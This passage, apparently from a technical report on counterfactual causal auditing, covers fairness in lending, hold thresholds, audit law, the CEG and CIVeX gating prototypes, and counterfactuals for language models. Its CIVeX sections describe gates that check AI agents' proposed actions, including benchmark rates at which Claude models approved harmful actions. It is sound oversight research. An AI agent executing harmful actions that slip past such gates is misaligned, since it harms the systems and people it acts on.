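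Delay also raises H. If a long queue doubled it to 2, the threshold would rise to one third. The flagged decisions, at 27%, would then fall below it, and the lender would do better to release them than to hold them. Much of this cost falls on applicants. An applicant waiting for a review may lose the house she wanted to buy, and even a refusal is more useful if it arrives in time for her to try another lender. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that auditors should treat the costs of delay and appeals as part of a system's performance. A lender that counted only its own costs could set both L and H wrongly.

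Approvals need separate treatment. In the loan model, 12 of every 13 approvals in group 0 would become refusals under do(A = 1). Holding them all would delay loans to nearly every successful applicant in group 0 without giving a loan to anyone in group 1. If the lender has enough money for everybody who qualifies, releasing these approvals takes nothing from anyone else, so L is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1. Where places are limited, as in hiring, approving one person can mean refusing another, so L is higher.

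### Scores, prices and loan terms

For a decision that is not simply yes or no, the auditor has to define how large a change counts. One option is to set a tolerance ε and replace the flip probability with

P(|D − D_{A←0}| > ε)

where D is the actual score, price or loan amount and D_{A←0} is its value under do(A = 0). Suppose the lender accepts everybody and charges 15% interest minus 0.1 percentage points for each point of the score. The first applicant pays 10.7% on her 43 points and would have paid 9.3% on 57. Everyone in group 1 pays 1.4 points more than they would have paid in group 0. With a tolerance of 1 point the audit flags them all, and with a tolerance of 1.5 points it flags none.

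A gate can avoid this all-or-nothing result by using the size of the expected harm. On a loan of 10,000, the higher rate costs the applicant 140 a year, which the lender can compare with the cost of a review. The direction of the difference also matters, since an undercharge does not harm the applicant.

*A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to loan terms. It computes the terms each person would have received if their sex had been different, both in total and along the direct path alone. In 2017 mortgage records from New York, the median woman would have received a loan about $29,500 larger in total, and about $6,700 larger along the direct path. In Texas the figures were about $19,400 and $2,700. The method assumes no hidden confounders. It also treats the loan amount as the bank's decision,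 although borrowers usually choose how much to ask for, so part of the gap may come from women requesting smaller loans.

A larger loan is not always better for the borrower, so Majumdar and colleagues also estimate how the counterfactual terms would have affected repayment. In a German dataset, women would have received slightly larger and longer loans if they had been men. With those terms, 2% of the women who defaulted would have repaid, but 3.5% of those who repaid would have defaulted. An auditor who looked only at the loan amount would have counted the difference as a disadvantage for women.

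### What follows a hold

A hold only stops a decision from taking effect. The lender then has to reverse the decision, ask a person to review it, or repair the AI.

Reversing individual decisions can create new inconsistencies. If the lender approves the first applicant, a member of group 0 with an identical file is still refused with 43 points. Whether that is unfair depends on what makes two people alike. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) distinguishes between comparing people as they are in the real world and comparing them in an adjusted world without the effects of the protected attribute. The two applicants are equal in the real world, but in the adjusted world the first has two more years in her job and higher pay. A lender who reverses her refusal has chosen the adjusted-world comparison and should be ready to explain it to the member of group 0.

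Inconsistencies within a group are harder to justify. The member of group 1 who scored 37 had a complete file and a flip probability of 1, so a reviewer might approve the loan. Suppose the second applicant really earns 32 thousand, which would give her 38 points. If the reviewer upholds her refusal because her file is incomplete, only the applicant with the lower score gets a loan. Rosenblatt and Witter propose that fair algorithms should keep the order of individuals within each protected group. Case-by-case reversals can break that order when reviewers see different evidence or only some applicants appeal.

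A reviewer can reduce these problems by recording the reason for each reversal and applying that reason to every similar case, including past ones. If the same reason keeps appearing, the lender needs to repair the AI. Adding 14 points for every member of group 1 would preserve the order within each group, but it could be unlawful because it uses group membership directly.

Majumdar and colleagues instead repair the training data by replacing the disadvantaged group's past loan terms and outcomes with estimated counterfactual ones, then train a new system on the result. Any error in the causal model passes into the new system. But because the lender controls the loan terms, it can offer the corrected terms to a small number of borrowers and check whether they repay as predicted. It could not use such a trial to test a claim about how an applicant's life would have gone in another group.

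### Passing with the wrong target

An AI can pass a counterfactual audit and still pursue the wrong goal. A lender might train its AI to find applicants who will pay a lot in late fees. If an applicant's group has no effect on whether they pay late, changing the group will not change the AI's decisions, but the AI will still favour people who struggle to repay.

Ragnedda and Ruiu discuss an algorithm, examined by researchers in 2019, that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the wrong target, using future costs as a substitute for medical need. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

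A counterfactual audit might have caught this, depending on which paths it listed as admissible. Race affected past spending, so an audit that rejected every path from race to the score could have found a problem, but one that accepted spending as a legitimate basis for the score could have passed the system. Testing whether the score responded to changes that ought to matter would have been more useful. For example, if a patient's illness worsened but poor access to care kept spending low, the score should still have risen.

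Ragnedda and Ruiu use the term "bias laundering" for cases where an institution turns a political choice into a technical target and an audit then lends it authority. They want audits to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, and why the chosen measure represents the real goal. Designers of a gate should therefore start by checking the target, before anyone calculates a flip probability.

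### Who chooses the graph

The audited institution, here the lender, has an interest in the result of a counterfactual audit and many chances to influence it. It can shape the graph and the list of admissible paths, and it can choose a high threshold or a wide tolerance. None of these choices requires false data, and each may look reasonable by itself.

An outside auditor has less reason to favour the lender but also knows less. Majumdar and colleagues take the decision-maker's perspective because it lets them assume access to everything that determined the loan terms. They note that an external auditor without some of this information would face hidden confounding. A sensible division of labour is for the lender to supply the data and explain its process, while somebody independent sets the graph, the admissible paths and the error costs before seeing any results. The auditor should publish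 these choices so the applicant can challenge them.

New York City requires auditors of hiring software to be independent. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a material financial interest in either company. The city does not approve auditors. Such independence would help with a causal audit, but an independent auditor could still rely on a causal graph that the employer supplied.

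### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must at least calculate the rate at which the tool selects people in each sex and race category, or scores them highly, and compare these rates as impact ratios. The law does not require a causal or counterfactual test. If the loan model were a hiring tool, the ratio for group 1 would be 4% divided by 52%, or 0.08. An AI that added 14 points for everyone in group 1 would have a ratio of 1, whatever the effect on individuals.

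The law also does not make the audit a gate, since NYC DCWP states that employers must publish a summary of the audit but need not take any specific action based on the results. Other discrimination laws still apply. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) allows auditors to exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data when they calculate impact ratios. A counterfactual audit could still examine a decision about someone in such a category if the causal model holds for that group.

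Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, which could expose a poor proxy, such as health costs used to measure medical need. The article does not specify a causal or counterfactual test, though a provider could use one to meet these duties.

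The duties are also not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also gives more organisations a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as race, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could help auditors who need to know an applicant's group.

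European data-protection law comes closer to requiring counterfactuals, but it concerns explanations. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment. It held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that giving them the algorithm alone is not enough. The judgment, which the legal database BAILII reproduces, suggests that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A lender could meet that standard by telling the first applicant that the AI would have approved her if she had earned 40 thousand a year. The lender would not need a causal model or have to find out whether her group had affected her pay.

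## Two gates that have been built and tested

Two prototypes published in 2026 use causal models to gate AI decisions. Causal Evidentiary Governance (CEG) checks whether a lending model's decisions depend on forbidden reasons. CIVeX checks whether an AI agent's proposed action, such as a database change, is likely to do good.

### Causal Evidentiary Governance

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) requires a lender to publish its causal graph before deploying the model, with every edge labelled admissible or inadmissible. This stops the lender from choosing its graph after seeing the audit. In the loan model, for example, the lender might label the edge from group to income inadmissible and the rest admissible.

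For Kareem and Çeliktaş's own test, two experts independently proposed the causes of the decision and labelled the edges. Their agreement was 0.81 on which edges exist and 0.74 on which are admissible, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kareem and Çeliktaş settled the differences by consulting supervisory guidance and the causal fairness literature.

The audit then calculates the Causal Harm Rate:

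CHR = (1/N) Σ 1[Ŷ_{A←a′, π}(u_i) ≠ Ŷ_{A←a, π}(u_i)]

Here π is the set of inadmissible paths and u_i is the noise of case i. The attribute change propagates only along π, while admissible mediators keep their recorded values. The rate is the share of cases in which this path-specific change reverses the decision. A model complies if its rate is at most 0.05. Kareem and Çeliktaş do not derive this threshold from the consequences of errors.

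Suppose the direct pay gap is the only inadmissible path in the loan model. Changing group along that path reverses 8% of decisions about group 1 and 16% of decisions about group 0, so the rate is 0.12 and the lender's AI fails. But the decision about the refused applicant is not among the 12%, because she would still be refused on 47 points. An AI with a rate of 0.04 would pass, although 400 of every 10,000 decisions would depend on a forbidden reason. The rate also counts changes in either direction, and two-thirds of the changes here are approvals in group 0 that would become refusals.

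The threshold can therefore stop a lender from deploying a model, but it does not apply to decisions about individual applicants. A gate on those decisions would have to use the individual terms of the sum.

CEG produces a signed Decision-Evidence Packet for every decision. The packet contains the applicant's data, the prediction, the contribution of each path, a short counterfactual explanation, the model and policy versions, and a digest of the published graph. A digest is a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The lender signs the packet and combines its digest with those of other packets in a Merkle tree, a structure in which one signed code covers thousands of records. A packet edited later no longer matches that code.

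To check one packet out of 10,000, an auditor needs about 70 other digests, which is still a small download. Kareem and Çeliktaş put the number at three, but their tree has 32 branches at each node, so the auditor also needs the digests of the neighbouring branches. They report that one processor thread builds 10,000 packets in 122 milliseconds, or about 82,000 a second, but that 32 workers together handle only 4,120 a second. The second figure may include steps that the first leaves out.

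### Four simulated lenders

Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the rate on 10,000 simulated loan applicants, whose overall characteristics they matched to published totals from the Palestine Monetary Authority. They had no records of individual borrowers. The simulation draws each applicant's gender and age at random, uses them to generate a debt-to-income ratio and a credit score, and then generates the lending outcome from those. Four variants of the simulation differ in the bias the researchers added. The table shows the results for one type of classifier on 2,000 test cases.

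| Variant | Causal Harm Rate | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, described as having no gender effect | 0.012 | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| Gender acts only through admissible variables | 0.000 | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| Direct penalty for women | 0.430 | 45.0% | 16.3% |
| Penalty for applicants over 55, as a proxy for gender | 0.386 | 30.6% | 20.9% |

In the second row, women's approval rate is 6.6 percentage points lower than men's. A demographic parity check flags this gap, and a test of full counterfactual fairness gives 0.06, but the Causal Harm Rate is zero because the lender has declared the paths behind the gap admissible. In the last two rows, the rate is far above 0.05, as it should be if the added bias runs along forbidden paths.

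However, the printed equations do not support all of these numbers. The first two variants have the same equations, which include the effects of gender on debt and credit score. This explains why their approval rates match exactly, but it also means that the baseline does have a gender effect. The paper does not explain why the same equations would produce a rate of 0.012 in one case and 0.000 in the other.

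The age-proxy result is a bigger problem because, in the printed equations, everyone's age comes from the same distribution, whatever their gender. Changing an applicant's gender therefore can't move them across the age of 55 or change a decision by that route, so the rate should be 0 instead of 0.386. The code may contain a link from gender to age that the paper leaves out, or the audit may have changed age directly. In the second case, 0.386 would measure how much decisions depend on age.

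The figure for the direct penalty also looks too high. Gender is random in this simulation, and both the penalty and the indirect effects appear to work against women. In such a model, the share of decisions that depend on gender by any path equals the gap in approval rates, as in the loan model, where both are 48%. The share that depends on one path can't exceed that gap. Here the gap is 28.7 percentage points, but the reported figure is 43%. To reach 43%, at least 7% of decisions would have to change in women's favour, which a penalty on women should not cause. A classifier trained on limited data can behave irregularly, but an irregularity this large needs an explanation. Men's approval rate also rises from 32.1% to 45.0%, which is odd because the penalty applies only to women.

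Some of the invented applicants are unrealistic too. The random term in the debt equation is so large that more than a third of all the invented applicants would have a negative debt-to-income ratio.

### Leaving out the forbidden edge

In another test, Kareem and Çeliktaş kept the simulation's penalty on women but deleted the direct edge from gender to the outcome in the audit's graph. The rate fell from 0.430 to 0.012, so a discriminatory model would have passed. Adding an edge that did not exist in the simulation changed the rate only slightly, to 0.445.

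This matters a lot for CEG because the audited lender publishes the graph. If the lender chose a graph that suited it, the signed packets would prove only that the audit had used that graph. A gap of 28.7 percentage points in approval rates should still make a regulator suspicious.

The rate of 0.012 is puzzling. If the removed edge was the only forbidden path, the audit has nothing left to change, and the rate should be exactly 0. The 0.012 rate also equals the baseline rate to three decimal places, with the same confidence interval, although the two come from different simulated data.

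A hidden confounder had less effect in their tests. With the strongest one they tried, the lower end of the confidence interval for the direct penalty was still about 0.21, well above the threshold.

### The German Credit result

Kareem and Çeliktaş also applied the rate to German Credit, a widely used set of 1,000 real loan records. The rate for the direct effect of sex was 0.204, compared with a demographic parity gap of 0.087. They conclude that statistical measures understate the harm when admissible differences between the groups partly hide a forbidden effect. This could happen if women had better credit histories but the lender marked them down, so that the two effects nearly cancelled in the approval rates.

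But these records do not reliably show anyone's sex. They combine sex and marital status in one variable. *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, states that sex cannot be recovered from this variable because single men share a code with women who are not single. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), many fairness papers continued to extract sex from it after the correction. Kareem and Çeliktaş cite the older release. If they derived sex from this variable in the usual way, the 0.204 describes a change between two mixed groups and is weak evidence about discrimination against women.

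Even with correct labels, nobody knows the true rate for these records, which date from 1973 to 1975. Kareem and Çeliktaş assume the forbidden edge is present, so the result can't confirm that the method finds real discrimination.

An earlier system by one of the researchers had a similar weakness. In *FATE-Compliant ML Architecture with Blockchain-Verifiable Auditing*, Kareem (2025) added an artificial penalty for applicants from Gaza to the German Credit data and set the system to raise an alert when their approval rate fell below 85% of the rate for the West Bank. Their approval rate was 63% of the West Bank rate with an ordinary classifier and 90% with the corrected one, while accuracy fell from 82% to 79%. Kareem left a trial with the Palestine Monetary Authority for future work. CEG uses the authority's published totals but has not yet had that trial.

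### CIVeX and its causal certificate

*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a gate for language agents, which are language models that can operate software. Existing safeguards check whether an agent's command has the right format and whether the agent has permission to give it, but not whether the command will have the effect the agent expects. For example, servers in past records may run better after a restart only because engineers tend to restart them when the load is about to drop.

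The agent first describes its proposed action in an action frame. This names the tool, the variable that the action would change and its new value, the outcome that matters, the expected cost, and whether the action is reversible. CIVeX then asks what the average outcome would be under that intervention, and whether past records and a causal graph supplied in advance are enough to identify the answer. There are four possible verdicts:

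| Can the records identify the effect? | Further condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The effect is reliably non-negative and the cost is within the limit | Execute |
| Yes | Either condition fails | Reject |
| No | The action is reversible and the cost is within the limit | Experiment |
| No | Either condition fails | Abstain |

"Reliably non-negative" means a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the effect is at least zero. After an experiment, the agent resubmits the action with the new data.

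In Rovai's worked example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database table to speed up searches. Query volume and write volume affect both the decision to add an index and the speed of the database. CIVeX therefore compares tables with and without an index at equal volumes, a method called backdoor adjustment. The estimated saving is 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85. The cost of 0.05 is below the limit of 0.5, so the verdict is to execute.

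CIVeX issues a causal certificate for the action, listing the graph, the assumptions, why the effect is identifiable, the estimate and its lower bound, a digest of the data, and a limit on possible harm. If the graph had contained a hidden common cause of indexing and speed, the same records would not have been enough to identify the effect, and CIVeX would have called for an experiment.

Rovai proves a limit on how often the gate makes a harmful mistake. If θ is the true average effect of an action and α is 0.05, then

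P(execute and θ < 0) ≤ α

The proof relies on four assumptions:

- Treating one case does not affect another. This could fail if two databases share a server.
- The graph is correct.
- The records include cases with and without the action at all relevant values of the variables used for adjustment.
- The estimate is consistent, and its confidence bound is as reliable as stated.

The limit allows 50 harmful executions for every 1,000 proposed actions. If CIVeX executed only 100 of the 1,000, half of its executions could be harmful. Rovai explains this next to the proof but elsewhere describes the result as a limit on the error rate per execution, which the proof does not establish.

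### Tests with mild and severe confounding

Rovai built a benchmark of 1,890 simulated cases covering six kinds of task, such as database indexing, service restarts and changes to log storage. About half of the actions are harmful, and which ones can't be determined from their names. The hidden confounder is weak or absent in 1,050 cases. In the other 840, it is strong enough to make harmful actions look beneficial in the records and beneficial ones look harmful.

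A gate that executes a beneficial action earns the size of the effect minus a penalty of 0.05. If it executes a harmful action, it loses the size of the effect plus the same penalty. Refusing a harmful action earns the full size of the effect, while refusing a beneficial one loses only 30% of it, which is why a gate that never acts still gets a positive score. The table shows the average score and, in brackets, the share of all cases in which the gate executed a harmful action.

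| Gate | Moderate confounding | Adversarial confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the effects | 2.90 (0%) | 2.76 (0%) |
| CIVeX | 2.29 (0%) | 2.23 (0%) |
| CIVeX without experiments | 2.04 (0%) | 0.99 (0%) |
| Simple policy gate | 2.90 (0%) | −0.27 (28.3%) |
| Claude Opus, reasoning step by step | 2.28 (0.2%) | 1.65 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet, reasoning step by step | 2.08 (2.3%) | 1.82 (1.0%) |
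| Always abstain | 1.43 (0%) | 0.99 (0%) |

CIVeX executed no harmful action in any of the 1,890 cases. Under moderate confounding, the policy gate, which relies on the association in the records, did as well as perfect knowledge would have, while CIVeX was too cautious and executed only about 60% of the beneficial actions. Under adversarial confounding, the policy gate did worse than never acting.

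Which gate is better therefore depends on how common severe confounding is. By these scores, CIVeX has the higher average once more than about 20% of cases are adversarial. A user who would penalize harmful actions more heavily than Rovai did would prefer CIVeX at a lower share. The benchmark can't be used to estimate the share in practice, because Rovai chose the confounding to make the records misleading.

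The third row shows where CIVeX's advantage comes from. Under moderate confounding, certificates alone raised the score from 1.43 to 2.04, and experiments added another 0.25. Under adversarial confounding, the whole gain over always abstaining came from experiments.

These experiments are idealised. When CIVeX requests an experiment and the case allows one, the benchmark supplies data in which the action was assigned at random. A real company would have to find enough comparable databases, add indexes to a random selection, and wait for results. The trial could also do harm, since some databases would receive a bad change, but the benchmark counts harm only when the gate's final verdict is to execute a harmful action. Under adversarial confounding, the test mainly shows that a gate does well if it detects when it needs a randomised trial and can easily get one.

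### Language models as the gate

Rovai also gave the same graph and a summary of the records to two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked them for a verdict. When Opus had to answer in a single word, it executed harmful actions in 5.7% of moderate cases and 10.2% of adversarial ones. When it could reason before answering and was given two worked examples and an explicit rule about the lower bound, it almost matched CIVeX under moderate confounding.

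Under adversarial confounding, Opus executed no harmful actions but carried out only 20.0% of actions correctly, compared with 39.4% for CIVeX. It often abstained where CIVeX ran an experiment. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the models to abstain when in doubt. The step-by-step tests under adversarial confounding covered only five of the seven batches of cases because Rovai's budget ran out.

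A fixed algorithm has the advantage of applying the lower-bound rule every time, whereas a language model may reason incorrectly. But Rovai tested only two models and two prompt styles, and limits the conclusion to them.

### How much the zero shows

Zero errors in 1,890 cases would suggest a true error rate below about 0.16% if the cases were independent. But they came from seven batches, each with its own random seed. If the cases within a batch tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence amounts to seven successes, and the upper limit is 42.9%. Rovai recommends the second figure for generalising from the result. The 42.9% limit is probably too pessimistic for more cases from the same simulator, but neither figure applies to real systems with other kinds of confounding.

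Rovai tested the effect of errors in the graph by removing some of the measured confounders. CIVeX still executed no harmful actions, although its correct executions fell from 32.4% to 17.9% of cases. But he also marked the graph to show that each removed confounder was now a hidden common cause, which an expert who had overlooked the confounder would not do. These marks gave the gate the location of the confounding, so it could respond by experimenting or abstaining.

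In a follow-up paper, *Who Verifies the Graph?*, Rovai (2026) acknowledges that this test covered only confounding that the graph declares, and finds that the zero does not hold when the graph is wrong. Rovai also repeats the original adversarial test and gets a similar score, 2.27 compared with 2.23.

### Data from outside the benchmark

The best evidence for the certificates comes from 7,470 cases that combine real data from a US trial of an infant health programme with simulated outcomes. The action was harmful in 487 cases, and CIVeX executed it in only 10 of them. When it ran no experiments, it made the same number of errors and still executed most of the beneficial actions. The graph for these cases came from earlier research and listed all 25 background variables as confounders, so this tested the gate with a graph there was good reason to trust.

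A test on real logs from ZOZO, a Japanese fashion retailer, is much less convincing than it sounds. The task was to identify products with above-average click rates when the site recommended products at random. Rovai reports that CIVeX made no false executions, while half of the products a naive method chose were wrong. But both methods were correct on 27 of the 48 products (56.2%).

The other figures in the results imply that CIVeX avoided false executions by executing nothing. The naive method chose 16 products, 8 of them wrongly, so it must have correctly rejected 19 to reach its 27 right answers. Those 19 and the 8 wrong choices make 27 products that should have been rejected, which leaves 21 that should have been chosen. CIVeX chose none of the 27, and those correct rejections account for all its right answers, so it can't have chosen any of the 21 either.

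In a third check, CIVeX estimated that a job-training programme raised earnings by $1,676, close to the $1,794 found in a randomised trial. The estimate used data from the trial itself, where random assignment had already removed the confounding, so the result is weak evidence of how CIVeX handles misleading records.

### Reasons for a decision and effects of an action

CEG checks the reasons for a decision, which is a counterfactual question, while CIVeX checks the effects of an action, which is an interventional one. For the refused applicant, CEG would check whether the AI would have approved her if her group had been different along the forbidden paths. To use CIVeX, somebody would have to propose approving her as the action and choose an outcome, such as the lender's profit. CIVeX would then check whether approving applicants like her raises profit on average.

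A lender could check CIVeX's answer, but not CEG's, by approving a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse. However, CIVeX would not detect discrimination. The lender's AI might have refused this applicant because of her group whether or not approving members of group 1 is profitable on average.

If the graph is wrong, CIVeX has one advantage over CEG, because an experiment can expose an error in its forecast before the action is taken at scale. With CEG, an outsider would have to challenge the graph itself, using evidence about what determines the debts and credit scores of the lender's applicants.

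Nobody appears to have deployed either gate, or to have replicated one outside the two projects. Kareem and Çeliktaş list an audit of a working lender as future work, and Rovai lists a case study on real company workflows. Kareem and Çeliktaş have released their code, so an outsider could start by checking whether it contains the missing link between gender and age.

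## Auditing language models and agents

So far the lender's AI has been a simple scoring formula. Suppose the lender replaces it with a language model that reads an application letter and answers "approve" or "refuse". The auditor can no longer change one fact by editing one number in a file, because a single edit to a letter can alter several facts at once. The model's answers are also partly random, so the same letter can get a refusal on one run and an approval on the next.

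### Sampling as noise

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and a sampler draws one of them. Suppose the model refuses an applicant with probability 0.6 after reading the original letter and 0.5 after reading an edited version. Given that it read the original and refused the applicant, would it also have refused after reading the edited version?

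Running the model again on the original letter would turn 40% of refusals into approvals. An auditor who runs the model on the edited letter gets a refusal half the time, which suggests a flip probability of 0.5, but most of that comes from the new draw rather than the edit.

A counterfactual holds the sampler's random draw fixed while the input changes. Suppose the sampler draws a number U between 0 and 1, and the model refuses the original letter if U is below 0.6 and the edited letter if U is below 0.5. If the model refused the original letter, U was below 0.6. Given that, the probability that it would also have refused the edited letter is 0.5/0.6, or 5/6, so the probability that the edit would have flipped the decision is 1/6.

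This calculation assumes that low values of U lead to refusal for both letters. If the sampler instead refused the edited letter when U was above 0.5, only values between 0.5 and 0.6 would lead to refusal for both, and the flip probability would be 5/6. Each letter's refusal rate is the same under both samplers, so an auditor who sees only the answers can only narrow the flip probability to between 1/6 and 5/6. Since this range includes the earlier threshold of 0.2, a gate would refer the refusal.

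The developer can narrow the range by recording the random numbers and reusing them when rerunning the actual sampler on the edited letter. The developer can instead switch sampling off, so that the model always picks the most likely token. This removes the noise, but the audit then covers a different decision rule from the lender's, unless the lender also runs the model without sampling.

### The Gumbel-max model

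Researchers usually represent the draw with the Gumbel-max model. The language model gives each token v a score λ_v, and the sampler adds independent noise U_v from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest total:

token = argmax_v (λ_v + U_v)

This rule picks each token with exactly the probability the language model gives it. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed it because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. This means that an intervention can change the actual outcome to a different one only if it makes the different one more likely relative to the actual one. They show that some samplers lack this property. In their example with four outcomes, an intervention lowers the probability of outcome 3 and leaves that of outcome 2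 unchanged, yet one sampler changes an actual outcome 2 to outcome 3.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) apply the rule to whole texts. For each token in the original text, the abduction step draws noise values under which the model would have picked that token. The auditor then edits the prompt or the model and generates the text again with those values. Many noise values fit the original text, so the counterfactual text is partly random. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, the model picks token A over token B when their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3, the model would certainly still have picked A.

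Counterfactual stability is enough to determine the flip probability (1/6 for the first letter) only when there are two options. Suppose the lender's model has a third option, referring a case, and an edit raises the probability of approving from 0.2 to 0.4, lowers the probability of referring from 0.4 to 0.2, and leaves the probability of refusing at 0.4. The table compares the Gumbel-max model with samplers that draw one number between 0 and 1 and divide that range into one interval per option, in a fixed order.

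| Sampler | Refusals that would become approvals |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1/6 |
| One number, in the order approve, refuse, refer | 1/2 |
| One number, in the order refuse, refer, approve | 0 |

All three samplers produce the same probabilities, and none violates counterfactual stability in this case. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom and Maddison, 2021) proposes choosing among noise models by a measurable criterion, such as which one gives the lowest-variance estimate of an effect. The method trains a family of models that includes Gumbel-max as a special case. But lower variance isn't evidence that the chosen noise model is correct.

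Even knowing the real sampler may not help much, because it would be strange for an applicant's complaint to depend on the order in which the lender's software lists its options. For a single answer such as "refuse", the drop in probability from 0.6 to 0.5 may be a better basis for a complaint than any of these flip probabilities.

### Counterfactuals about actions

A decision is often longer than one token. The lender's model might write "we are unable to offer you a loan" or "your application was unsuccessful", and an audit should treat both as refusals. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that token-level counterfactuals fail here because they always make the original token more likely, whatever it means in the new context. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual,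 it meets a lion and option 2 is to face it. Keeping the noise behind the token "2" makes the agent more likely to face the lion, even though its original choice was cautious.

The method adds a variable for the meaning of an action, such as cautious or courageous. It infers the noise behind that meaning, works out which meaning the agent's action would have had in the counterfactual situation, and samples an action with that meaning. An outside auditor could use the method because it requires only samples from the model, but it takes many samples and someone has to define the categories of meaning.

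Pona and colleagues tested the abstract method on 250 biographies written by GPT-2 XL, a small language model from 2019. Following Ravfogel and colleagues, they shifted the model's internal states from values typical of men's biographies to values typical of women's. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases with the abstract method and 40% with token-level counterfactuals. In another test, they replaced the last token of Reddit comments and checked whether the continuation kept its emotion. With Llama 3.2 1B, another small model, the emotion changed in 5% of cases with the abstract method and 37% with the token-level one. When a language model rather than people chose the categories, the figures rose to 41% and 67%, so the results depend heavily on the choice of categories.

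Pona and colleagues count a low rate of change as a success because they want the new text to keep the meaning of the original. An auditor may want to see such changes. If changing the subject of a biography to a woman also changes her profession from surgeon to nurse, that may be the bias the auditor is looking for, and a method that favours the original profession could hide it.

### Editing a concept in a text

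The refused applicant might write in her letter that she returned to work five years ago after maternity leave. Replacing "maternity leave" with "military service" changes her apparent sex, but also the reason for her absence and perhaps what a reader would infer about her health and family costs. If the decision changes, the auditor can't tell which of these differences caused it. The edit is also an attribute swap, so it leaves her tenure and pay unchanged.

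*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) separates this problem into three parts. The first is a causal model of the concepts, which here are group, tenure and income. The second turns the concepts into an input while keeping its other features fixed, such as the applicant's way of writing. The third is the AI being audited. Bjøru and colleagues then calculate the probability of sufficiency, the chance that introducing a concept would have produced a certain output in cases where both the concept and the output are absent. This is the flip probability for those cases. If the equations between concepts are only partly known, the framework gives a range for this probability. Bjøru and colleagues demonstrated the framework on classifiers of face photographs, where generating a realistic input is a different problem from rewriting a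 letter.

People can write counterfactual text inputs by hand. CEBaB, a benchmark from 2022, contains restaurant reviews that crowdworkers rewrote to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the service. An auditor can estimate that aspect's effect on a model by comparing the model's outputs on the original and rewritten reviews. People are good at keeping a text natural, but someone who makes the food sound worse may also make the whole review sound angrier. To check for such side effects, an auditor can also collect paraphrases that change no concept and use them as a baseline, as the audits of medical images did with regenerated X-rays.

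### Setting states inside the model

An auditor with full access to a language model can also intervene inside it. The network is a structural causal model. Its variables are the activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next), and its trained weights determine the equations. The auditor knows all of these, and so can set some activations to new values, run the rest of the network and observe the result.

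Activations aren't labelled with concepts such as "tenure", so researchers often look for a concept by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise it from the activations. A probe can succeed by relying on information that the network stores but never uses. The same activations may also encode several concepts.

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues presented in 2025 as a theoretical foundation for work on the inner mechanisms of networks, sets a stricter standard. Roughly, a simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if each intervention on the simple model matches an intervention on the activations, and the two give the same output. Suppose an analyst claims that the lender's network adds income to twice the tenure and holds tenure in a certain group of activations. The lender's formula gives a member of group 0 with five years and 37 thousand a score of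 47, and the network also refuses. The analyst can test the claim by copying in those activations from a run on somebody with seven years:

- If they carry tenure, the network should now approve, because the formula gives 37 + 14 = 51.
- If they carry only tenure, copying them from somebody with five years and a different income should change nothing.

A probe could pass without either of these results. Even so, a few successful swaps don't show that the simple model holds for every applicant, and an analyst who searches enough groups of activations may find one that passes by chance.

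The biography experiment shows how hard it is to isolate a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues reported that shifting the gender of a biography can also change the profession, which Pona and colleagues attribute to biases in the model and its training data. But the shift came from comparing biographies of men and women, who often have different jobs, so it may have carried information about profession too. In that case, the change in profession would result from a flaw in the intervention and would not show whether the model associates women with certain jobs.

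Like an attribute swap, even a perfect intervention on gender inside the network would leave the tenure and pay in the applicant's letter unchanged.

### Project Ariadne and edited reasoning

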